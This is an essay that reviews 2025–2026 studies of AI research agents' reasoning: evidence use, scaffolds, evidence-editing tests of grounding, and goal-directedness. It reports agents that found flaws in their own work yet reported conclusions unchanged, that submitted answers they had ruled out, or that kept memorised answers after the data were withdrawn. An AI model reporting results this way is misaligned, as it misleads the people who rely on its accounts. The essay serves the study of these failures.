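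In a second pass, the labelling model joined the steps with arrows. An arrow can run from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it, from a test to its result, or from a result to a judgement it informs or a hypothesis it contradicts. An update is an arrow from a hypothesis to its revised version. Software then searched the graphs for patterns. For instance, a hypothesis with no arrow to a test is an untested claim, and a result with no outgoing arrow is unused evidence.

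In one published trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows a molecule's hydrogen atoms as signals. The size of each signal gives the number of hydrogens that produce it.

1. The agent's hypothesis was that the compound was an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group has two identical methyl groups, each with three hydrogens.
2. As a test, it simulated the spectrum that such a molecule would have.
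3. The evidence was a mismatch. The simulated signal for the methyl groups came from six hydrogens, but the measured signal at almost the same position came from three.
4. The agent drew the right judgement and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." The labelling model added an arrow marking a contradiction of the hypothesis.
5. In its final answer, the agent remarked that simulations can have errors, listed four signals in the compound's favour and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. This was a commitment.

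The software recorded a contradiction without repair because no arrow leads from the hypothesis to a revised one. The agent's excuse was also bad, since a simulation can put a signal slightly in the wrong place, but the six hydrogens follow from the definition of an isopropyl group. One of the four signals the agent listed as support also counts against its answer. That signal has four peaks, which normally means that the neighbouring carbon atoms have three hydrogens in total, but in an isopropyl group they would have six.

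### How often agents used their evidence

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| It made a claim and did not test it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are percentages of traces, not steps, so a single unused result is enough to put a trace in the 68 per cent. An agent that overlooked only one result in twenty would still have a 1 − 0.95²², or about 68 per cent, chance of overlooking at least one in a run with 22 results. The figures also don't mean that agents revised a quarter of their refuted hypotheses. Many traces may have contained no refutation, for example because the agent's first hypothesis was correct.

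Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after a refutation in 41 per cent of its traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23 per cent. The figures were 21 and 24 per cent for GPT-4o, and 13 and 8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. (The text of the study's appendix gives much lower revision rates for the first two models, 4 and 1 per cent, but the headline figure of 26 per cent fits the table's rates, given here.) Ríos-García and colleagues write that stronger models reason with the same structure as weaker ones and only do more of it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's revision rate was about three times that of GPT-OSS-120B, which is hard to reconcile with their claim.

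They also argue that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the problem. Agents left evidence unused in 82 per cent of traces on tasks with a known route and in 60 per cent on tasks where they had to infer something hidden, which is a small improvement. But untested claims were more common on the inference tasks, at 63 per cent, and agents rarely ran several independent tests of one hypothesis on any kind of task. This last result is probably the most damaging, because a chemist identifying an unknown substance would rarely trust a single test.

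### The base model and the scaffold

To find out what determines success, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave each model short questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. They estimated the model's ability with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A second statistical model used these abilities to predict success on the research tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that this second model explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

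The share of variance a factor explains depends on which versions of it are compared. The two scaffolds differed only in how the model expressed its tool calls. If a school compared two textbooks that differed only in typeface, the choice of textbook would explain almost none of the variation in marks, but textbooks could still matter. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out scaffolds with separate planners, retrieval or several cooperating agents, and that their scores apply only to minimal scaffolds.

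They base their main argument that scaffolds in general can't help on another experiment. They ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed traces. They then started new runs partway through an old trace, keeping either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two. The software repeated the old tool calls to put files and samples in the matching state, and the agent continued as if it had taken those steps itself.

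On the task of training a program to predict material properties, giving agents the first one or two steps of a successful run raised their success rate. On the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. When they received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate on the spectra and ion tasks fell to 12 per cent or less. Agents that questioned the conclusions they inherited should have recovered more often, although in the ion task a failed run may already have used up the limited sample.

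Ríos-García and colleagues regard this as an extreme form of scaffolding. It is extreme in that a nearly complete trace contains most of the answer, but it only shows the agent an example of good reasoning. The experiment did not test scaffolds that impose a rule, such as one that rejects a final answer while a contradiction is unresolved.

The same runs show how unreliable the agents were. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts succeed is

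Pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in all of five attempts (0.5⁵). On the spectra and ion tasks, the probability that every attempt succeeded fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. Some of this decline was inevitable, because the experiment used tasks that agents solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Still, a good answer from one run of such an agent gives little reason to expect the same answer from another run.

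### Reading reasoning from text

A missing arrow can mean that the agent failed to connect two things or that the labelling model missed the connection. Several features of the method make the second likely. The labelling model received 20 messages at a time, so it could not link a result to a judgement much later in the run. It was instructed to leave out an arrow if it was unsure. The instructions also allowed no arrow from a result directly to the next test, so an agent that read a result and sensibly changed its experiment without first writing an interpretation would seem to have ignored the result. Everything a tool returned counted as evidence, even a list of files. The 68 per cent is therefore probably too high, especially for tasks with a known route, which involve a lot of routine file handling.

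Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with one another 92.6 per cent of the time, which sounds reassuring, but their average score on Cohen's kappa was only 0.067. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The experts approved nearly every label. Two people who each approved 96 per cent of the labels at random would agree about 92 per cent of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that corrects for such lopsided verdicts, and it gives 0.853. Both numbers are compatible with experts who rarely objected to a label and, when they did, seldom objected to the same one. Approving the arrows that are there also doesn't reveal the ones that are missing.

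Even perfect labels would describe only what the model wrote. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, conclude from earlier experiments that a model's explanations do not reliably show how it produced its output. In one of those experiments, models followed social biases that their written reasoning never mentioned, and later work found similar behaviour in current reasoning models. The graphs may therefore exaggerate how much a research agent ignores, because it can use a result without writing about it. They may also make its reasoning look better than it is, because an agent can write a thoughtful revision that has no influence on what it does next.

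Some failures can be identified despite this problem. The isopropyl trace shows that the agent submitted a compound it had just ruled out, regardless of what really produced the answer. Contradictions within the record are therefore stronger evidence than apparent omissions. Researchers can also avoid relying on the text by editing the data and checking whether the answer changes. In a test of this kind in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents often noticed that evidence was missing but gave the original answer anyway.

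### Newer models and human scientists

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 100 published papers into research tasks, withheld the findings, and ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on each, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. A separate agent examined the text, code, data and final report of each of the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 82.5 per cent of runs, the research agent found a critical problem in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. In 60.8 per cent, it left contradictory evidence unaddressed. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9 per cent of all failures found.

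In one run, the agent had to recover physical parameters from six sets of simulated data, and its score was the average over the six. It correctly identified that its average was low because of the fluid-flow set, which scored −12.1. After one failed attempt to improve that score, it spent the rest of its effort on an easier set, raising that set's score from 0.38 to 0.79. This improved the average by about 0.07. Bringing the fluid-flow score halfway to zero would have improved it by about 1.0.

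The examining agent agreed fairly well with human experts (a kappa of 0.75), but Fei and colleagues consider failures of self-criticism among the hardest to judge. They attribute the failures to the base models because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. However, no base model ran in more than one scaffold, so their design can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether a better scaffold would help.

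Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents abandoned hypotheses too easily. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and a budget of thousands of dollars, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help and started with hypotheses similar to those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned about two days of exploration but stopped after five hours. Both of the agents' papers received clear rejections, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold had a similar outcome.

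Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with dropping a hypothesis so quickly. It gives the odds on a hypothesis H after a result E:

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being true, and runs a test so small that it would miss a real effect 60 per cent of the time. If there is no effect, the test finds nothing 95 per cent of the time. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.95, which lowers the probability to about 39 per cent, so the agent has reason to run a better test. If the test would miss a real effect only 5 per cent of the time, the same result would lower the probability to 5 per cent, and abandoning the hypothesis would be sensible.

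Dropping a hypothesis after a weak test could count as revision after a refutation in the graphs of Ríos-García and colleagues, a pattern they call productive. So more revision is not always better, and a count of revisions can't measure whether each one was proportionate to the evidence.

Automated reviewers raised many of the same objections to the work of Kirgis and colleagues' agents that human experts later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, similarly describes agents accepting results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. So the newer models seem better at noticing problems than at acting on them.

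It is hard to say how much worse agents reason than people, because Ríos-García and colleagues measure agents against ideals from the philosophy of science, such as Karl Popper's cycle of conjecture and refutation, and not against scientists doing the same tasks. Psychologists have known since Peter Wason's experiments around 1960 that people tend to look for cases that fit their hypothesis instead of ones that could refute it, so traces of human reasoning would presumably contain some of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues come closest to a comparison, because human teams had worked on the same two questions, but those teams had months and left no reasoning traces to label. Human scientists also have reviewers and rivals who can force them to address an objection.

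### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents carry on after noticing problems, a scaffold that makes this harder might help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built one called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a permanent register, with a probability that it is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence is a calculation or analysis, the agent must first certify that the result is trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of at least 0.8 and refuted only at 0.2 or less. An agent that cannot test a hypothesis further must shelve it and give a reason.

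The researchers tested the protocol on questions about crystals. A fixed computer model of the forces between atoms favours one crystal structure for some compounds and a different one for others, and the agent had to find out which structure each compound takes and explain the pattern. The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same base model, GPT-5.5, and the same calculation tools, but made and revised plans instead of using the register. Each agent did three runs. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol went through the whole cycle. When it moved from evidence to a different kind of step, that step was a belief update 78 per cent of the time, and after revising a hypothesis it usually ran another test.

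In one project, the agent proposed that a known electronic effect explained the arrangement of atoms in the crystal, and gave this a probability of 0.50. It lowered the probability to 0.14 after seeing the evidence. The agent then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Because both versions failed, it turned to a different electronic explanation, part of which remained in the final rule. With an ordinary trace, someone would have had to piece this history together from a long log.

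The contrast between the agents is partly due to how belief updates were counted. The analysis automatically counted an update whenever the agent with the protocol attached evidence and changed a probability. The planning agent had no such tool, so it could score only if another model recognised an update in its free text. The comparison also measured the agents' process rather than the quality of their answers. The agent with the protocol judged its own evidence, and none of the hypotheses it initially rated above 0.7 was refuted. Either its confident guesses were all good, or it tested them too gently. Weaker base models used the protocol poorly. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and carried out calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

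Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, provide the missing test of results. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, records the agent's hypotheses in a tree, with the evidence for and against each one and the agent's confidence in it. When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it must generate four candidates and choose among them. When it first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole tree, and the agent can then confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

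In the NewtonBench benchmark, agents run experiments to discover altered laws of physics. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the base model, accuracy rose from 46.6 per cent under ReAct to 60.9 per cent under EpiCompass. The share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent (about 38 to 23 of the 243 runs examined). Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1 to 19.8 per cent. The tendency to consider too few hypotheses hardly changed. Fei and colleagues had predicted something like this, arguing that a scaffold can react to a problem the agent has written down but not to the agent's failure to think of a second hypothesis.

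These results contradict the claim that scaffolds cannot repair research agents' reasoning, although the repair is partial. They also support Ríos-García and colleagues on the importance of the base model. Under ReAct, the three base models that Yu and colleagues tested scored from 37.7 to 66.5 per cent on NewtonBench, a spread of almost 29 points. EpiCompass added 6 to 15 points to each. The scaffold matters less than the model here, but far more than a 1.5 per cent share would suggest.

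### Revision by rule and acting for reasons

An agent that revises its beliefs because a protocol requires it may only be carrying out its developers' idea of good science. Takahara and Mizoguchi's planning agent had the same base model but recorded no belief updates, so the revisions came from the protocol. King's robot scientist Adam raised a similar doubt, because it chose informative experiments by a rule its builders had written.

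The protocol, however, leaves more open than Adam's rule did, because it determines when a belief may change but not how much a given result should count. The model assessed how much the result counted when the electronic explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14. People also revise their beliefs by rule. A clinical trial's plan can require researchers to state in advance which result would count as failure, and they still have their own reasons for accepting the outcome. So where a habit came from doesn't settle whether someone who follows it is acting for a reason.

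How the agent later uses the recorded belief matters more. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that a state counts as a belief because of its role in the agent's continuing activity. The agent should use it as a premise in further reasoning and act on it. An agent might record a number in a register and do neither. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering questions when the penalty for wrong answers became very high, even where their stated confidence was a reason to abstain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that capable models' stated probabilities carry a lot of information about their beliefs, although their actions did not always follow from those probabilities.

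Yu and colleagues have some evidence that recorded beliefs can guide a research agent. When they removed the belief updates from EpiCompass, accuracy on a set of chemistry problems fell from 79.0 to 67.9 per cent. On NewtonBench, accuracy fell by only about three points overall and rose on the simplest problems. A more direct test would be to change a recorded probability from 0.8 to 0.3 halfway through a run without changing the evidence. An agent that used its recorded beliefs would either choose different experiments or notice the discrepancy and correct the number.

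Agolli warns that requiring an agent to withdraw every conclusion it judges unjustified can make the agent worse. The process that keeps a conclusion may be sensitive to signs of sound reasoning that the agent cannot use when it criticizes itself. In a constructed example, an agent keeps 101 conclusions against its own criticism, of which 57 rest on sound reasoning and 44 on faulty reasoning. Withdrawing all of them would lose more good conclusions than bad ones. We don't know whether any existing agent is like this, and in the isopropyl trace the criticism was right and the agent should have accepted it. But Agolli's recommendation that criticism should lead to further checking, not automatic withdrawal, fits what EpiCompass does when an agent first submits its answer. It would also have suited the agents of Kirgis and colleagues, because better tests would have helped them more than permission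 to give up.

A research agent includes its scaffold, so a belief that the scaffold preserves can belong to the agent even if the base model would not have kept it. If that belief then guides the agent's experiments, revising it in response to evidence is at least a modest form of acting for reasons. Dung also requires that the agent can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The agents that Fei and colleagues studied could reflect on their reasons, since they found and accurately described the flaws in their own arguments, but in most runs they then reported the conclusion as though they had found none.

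## Whether the agents' answers follow the data

An answer is evidence-grounded if it changes when someone removes or reverses the evidence behind it. Ríos-García and colleagues looked for ignored evidence by reading traces. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the answers by editing the data and running the same agents again. Agents that had answered nearly every question correctly often gave the same answers after the evidence was removed.

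### Why one run is not enough

A benchmark usually compares an agent's final answer with an official answer key. Sometimes a second model also reads the agent's trace and judges the analysis. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither method can establish that an answer came from the data.

Let E be the data, τ the trace of a run on E, and a the answer. For any τ and a, there are two possible agents that both produce τ and a on E but respond differently when E is edited so that the evidence supports another answer. The first switches to that answer, while the second repeats a. Only the first is following the evidence, but an evaluator that receives only τ, a and the key has the same input for both agents, so it must give them the same score.

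The result is correct but weaker than it may sound, since it applies equally to a human scientist whom we observe only once. A trace can still be good evidence. If an agent computed the relevant comparison before answering, its answer probably depends partly on the data. The strength of this evidence depends on how often real agents would have given the same answer regardless of the data, and we need an experiment to find that out.

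### Editing the evidence

Most of Zhang and colleagues' experiment uses BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published studies of single cells. Each question comes with data on how active each gene was in each cell. One question asks which gene the researchers used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1.

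1. They fixed in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. For this question it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value.
2. They made a version with the evidence intact by shuffling the order of cells and genes and renaming the samples.
3. To withdraw the evidence, they deleted PECAM1 from the data.
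4. To reverse it, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that the data now support PAX7.
5. They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.
6. They ran the agent on each version separately, with the same prompt and no web access. It had to return an answer, its confidence, and a judgement of whether the data supported the answer.

During development, one agent noticed a swap because a file name had been left inside a compressed file. The researchers therefore ran every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such clues.

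Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) combines the results. Let W be the version with the evidence withdrawn, R the version with it reversed, k the key, and k′ the answer that R supports. Then

EGA = P[a(E) = k and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W) and a(R) = k′]

where a(E) is the agent's answer on E, and flagging W means stating that the data do not support an answer. An agent may use what it already knows, provided that its answer still responds to both edits. Guessing at random among four options would score about 5 per cent (¼ × ¾ × ¼).

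In one run on the tendon question, Claude Opus 5.5 answered PECAM1 on the original data, which satisfies the first condition. When PECAM1 was missing, it wrote "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". It reported that the data partially supported this answer, which doesn't count as a flag, so it failed the second condition. It also failed the third, because it still answered PECAM1 after the swap. The run therefore adds nothing to EGA, although the benchmark gave it full marks on all three versions. Zhang and colleagues call this noticing without acting, meaning that the edit appears in the agent's observations but doesn't affect its answer.

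All 16 runs on this question were correct on the original data.

| Runs | Answer after deletion | Answer after the swap | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1, flagged | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| All others (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy on the question is 100 per cent, and EGA is 3/16, or 19 per cent. After the swap, the five runs that followed the data scored no marks because the benchmark still used the original key.

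### How often agents followed the edits

Of BAISBench's 193 questions, 22 could be answered by computing a single statistic from the supplied data. Zhang and colleagues dropped four of these because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer key, leaving 18 questions from 13 studies. The three Claude models ran in Claude Code and the two GPT models in Codex, three times per version. Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research, ran Claude Sonnet 5 once per version.

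| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flagged withdrawn evidence | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 28% | 67% | 39% |

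On average, the three Claude agents in Claude Code were 95 per cent accurate with the data and 83 per cent accurate without it, but their EGA was only 41 per cent. Chance variation doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers only shuffled the files, the agents gave the same answer 98 per cent of the time, the same rate as in repeated runs on unchanged data.

Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing, which could be confusion as easily as good judgement. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to say that something is missing, every agent scores between 17 and 28 per cent.

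EGA can also count sound reasoning as ungrounded. In about a fifth of their correct runs, the Claude agents followed the evidence when it was reversed, but when it was withdrawn they still gave the answer in the key without flagging that the evidence was missing. One would expect this if they had ruled out the other options. If a question has one right answer among four genes and the data exclude three, choosing the fourth is a valid inference. Counting these runs as grounded would raise the Claude agents' figure to at most 61 per cent, the share of their runs that followed the reversed evidence.

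The answer format was one reason the agents noticed problems in the data without acting on them. After a withdrawal, the Claude agents said in 35 per cent of runs that the data could not decide the question, but in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the key answer. Zhang and colleagues then added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The agents never chose it on intact data but chose it in 57 per cent of withdrawal runs, and their credit for the key answer fell from 77 to 31 per cent. The option helped much less with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer and abstaining would be wrong.

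Having a language model judge the whole trace did not solve the problem, because the judge also received the original key. A run that followed reversed evidence outscored one that ignored it only 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the judge that matching the key was not enough, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

#### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow reversed evidence because it cannot analyse the data or because it already has an answer in mind. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues took ten questions that named genes and replaced each name with a meaningless code, such as G21386, in both the data and the text. The numbers stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recall what each gene does.

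With the names hidden, the Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed (94 to 91 per cent). They followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58, and their EGA rose from 39 to 69 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6-Terra in 87 per cent, both up from 53. The agents could evidently do the analysis, so when the names were visible, something other than the data was determining many of their answers, most likely what the models had learned in training.

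#### Synthetic genetics problems

The other four problems come from GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI benchmark of 129 problems that use simulated data. Li and Ho (2026) estimate in *GeneBench-Pro* that one problem would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) explains that simulation lets the developers know the whole causal structure and check that plausible but wrong analyses fail. Because the data are simulated, no published finding contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues chose problems for which they knew exactly how an edit would change the true answer.

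In one problem, swapping patients and controls reverses the sign of the correct answer, from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus estimated 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. Both estimates were too inaccurate to pass, but they followed the change in the data exactly. Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should have 53 per cent of the time, while repeated runs on identical data agreed 47 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 50 per cent on both measures. The agents' limitation here seems to be imprecise analysis, although four problems are too few to say much more. The agents also completely missed some cases in which the signal had been removed. When the researchers shuffled genotypes among donors, for example, the agents fitted a model and reported no effect without saying that the data had lost their signal.

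Li and Ho describe a similar "notice-act" gap on the full benchmark and find that stronger models improve mostly at acting on what they notice. In one problem, researchers estimate the amount of a protein from six of its fragments, two of which give misleading readings. GPT-5.5 corrected for differences between laboratory plates but averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol found the two that disagreed with the rest and left them out. Li and Ho chose such comparisons by hand, but pass rates also rose, from 12.0 to 28.7 per cent. On BAISBench, by contrast, the most accurate agents were not the most responsive to evidence. A plausible explanation is that a stronger model analyses unfamiliar data better but also recalls more published biology, so it can rely less on the data for questions like BAISBench's.

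### When distrusting the data is reasonable

PECAM1 is a well-established marker of endothelial cells, and PAX7 marks muscle stem cells. A biologist who opened a file showing the two reversed would suspect an error in the file. Suppose the reversed pattern is real in one tissue in 100,000, and one file in 1,000 contains an error that produces it. The odds are then 100 to 1 that the file is wrong, so PECAM1 is still the best answer.

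Zhang and colleagues accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust such data, but give three reasons why this doesn't excuse the agents. Most runs that kept the key after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than average (67 per cent). And agents treated surprising data as an error selectively, when it contradicted the expected answer.

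The point about unmentioned conflicts is the strongest. A scientist who overrules the data should say so, because readers may otherwise think the data support the conclusion. Sonnet did this in one run, where a gene for the rod cells of the eye appeared far more active in cone cells. It wrote that the gene's column "looks mis-annotated" and that it was answering from known biology. That seems a defensible way to handle the conflict. Even the agents that did not mention a conflict were not wholly misleading, since they claimed that the data fully supported the key in only 13 per cent of the runs that kept it.

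The 67 per cent figure is less convincing because it includes both of the questions that, according to Zhang and colleagues, allow a second valid analysis. Without those two, their results for individual questions show that agents followed the ordinary-looking reversals in 80 per cent of runs and the other reversals in 58 per cent. Reasonable distrust would produce this difference, but the 80 per cent comes from only five questions, and on one of them no run followed the reversal.

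Selective doubt isn't necessarily a fault, because surprising data are more likely to be wrong. It becomes a fault when the agent doesn't check. The experiment with hidden names can't show whether an agent's doubt is reasonable, because an agent with no expectations has no reason to distrust the data. A better test would supply several independent datasets with the same reversal, or tell the agent that someone had verified the labels. A reasonable agent should then accept the reversal.

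The wording of the tendon question is also a problem. Which marker "was used" to identify the cells depends on what the original researchers did, and editing the file doesn't change that. Questions that are clearly about the supplied data avoid this problem. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested language models on tables with altered facts and found that they often justified their answers with real-world knowledge instead of the values in the tables. Stronger models did this less, but they still did it.

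The set of questions is also small and unusual. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 53 per cent of BAISBench's questions without data, while most of the newer models answered 80 per cent or more of these 18. The newer models may know more, but the selected questions may also be closer to textbook knowledge. With so few questions, the 95 per cent interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39 to 80 per cent, so the differences between models are uncertain. The median Claude run on intact data took 30 seconds, so the test was very unlike a research project. No human biologists took the test, and some might well have kept PECAM1 too.

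### Using results to choose experiments

A research agent also has to decide what to try next, and researchers can test whether its choices depend on earlier results by shuffling those results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave agents five rounds to find genes that affect a chosen property of a cell. After each round, some agents received the true results and others received results randomly reassigned among the genes. The shuffling made no consistent difference. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones.

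A stronger model later gave a different result. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) had agents choose 100 genes per round for ten rounds, from a pool of about 8,000, and looked up the outcomes in an existing dataset. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 29.3 discoveries when given the true results, 20.4 when given none and 18.4 when given shuffled results. After finding one gene from a group that works together, an agent would test the rest of the group. The scaffold helped by listing the most common opening letters of successful genes' names, which related genes often share. The experiment shows that the whole system used the results, but the base model may account for only part of the improvement.

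With Claude Sonnet 4.5, true results made no significant difference. But 45 per cent of the genes it proposed were not among those available, and the software replaced many of its choices at random. The model may have drawn sensible conclusions but failed to turn them into usable choices. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) later confirmed that models from several families benefit from feedback, though less than a model trained specifically to use it.

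These experiments are better evidence than BAISBench about whether an agent aims to learn, because they concern what it decides to investigate. They are also easier in that the agent seldom has to give up something it already believes, since its knowledge from training helps it decide where to look but doesn't supply the answer.

Training might also make agents more likely to do that. The agent in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) learned partly from replaying its decisions with changed evidence. In one example, it was asked where a museum's founder was born. When the researchers deleted the passage with the answer, it replied that the evidence identified the founder but not her birthplace. However, the museum was fictional, so the agent had no remembered answer that could conflict with the evidence, and one example can't show how often it responds this way.

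### Responding to reasons

In philosophy, the basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common analysis is that the reason causes the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes an alternative, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. Withdrawing the evidence tests almost exactly this. If we count an answer as a belief, roughly two in five of the Claude agents' correct answers were not based on the supplied data by this standard.

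An agent that keeps its answer after the data are withdrawn may still have used both its memory and the data in the original run. Similarly, someone who reads a train's departure time on a timetable and also hears it from a guard will go on believing it after losing the timetable, even if the timetable was part of why they believed it. Reversing the evidence is more informative because the data then conflict with the agent's memory.

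Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, discuss a case that philosophers have disputed for decades. A lawyer has conclusive evidence that a client is innocent and recognises it as conclusive, but the evidence has no causal influence on the lawyer's belief. Some philosophers hold that the lawyer nevertheless bases the belief on the evidence. They could say the same of an agent that analyses the data correctly but would have given the same answer from memory. A laboratory should probably still be dissatisfied, because it wants an agent that would have noticed if the experiment had come out differently.

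In their account of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons from acting on them. A responsible agent must recognise reasons in a regular pattern, but the mechanism that produces its action need only be one that would respond to a sufficient reason in some other situation. Opus followed every reversal once the gene names were hidden, so its answer of PECAM1 does not show that it is incapable of responding to evidence. Whether it meets their condition depends on what counts as the same mechanism. If Opus recalled PECAM1 but reached its answers with hidden names by analysis, then the fact that its analysis responds to evidence is little reason to think that its recall does.

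These tests do not measure the beliefs and reflection that Dung requires, and even a perfect EGA would not show that an agent acts for reasons. A short program that computed the reference statistic, and reported when it could not, would score 100 per cent on these questions, yet nobody would say it acts for reasons. But the people who wrote such a program would already have decided which comparison answers the question, whereas the agents had to work that out themselves. Their success with hidden gene names shows that they usually could.

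## Measuring how far a language model works towards a goal

The Claude agents in Zhang and colleagues' gene experiments could analyse the data but often did not. Agents that were unable to do the analysis would get the same benchmark score. A measure of goal-directedness has to distinguish these two cases, because a system that does its best and fails is still working towards its goal.

### Ability and its use

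Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure it with a ratio:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and R* is the average score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and a GD of 0 means that it does no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated its abilities.

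R* is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what a model could do if it tried its hardest. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the model on parts of the task. Their tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading contains a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds errors drawn from that record to the true heights, picks the two blocks that now appear tallest, and calculates the true height of their tower. R* is the average of that height over 10,000 simulations.

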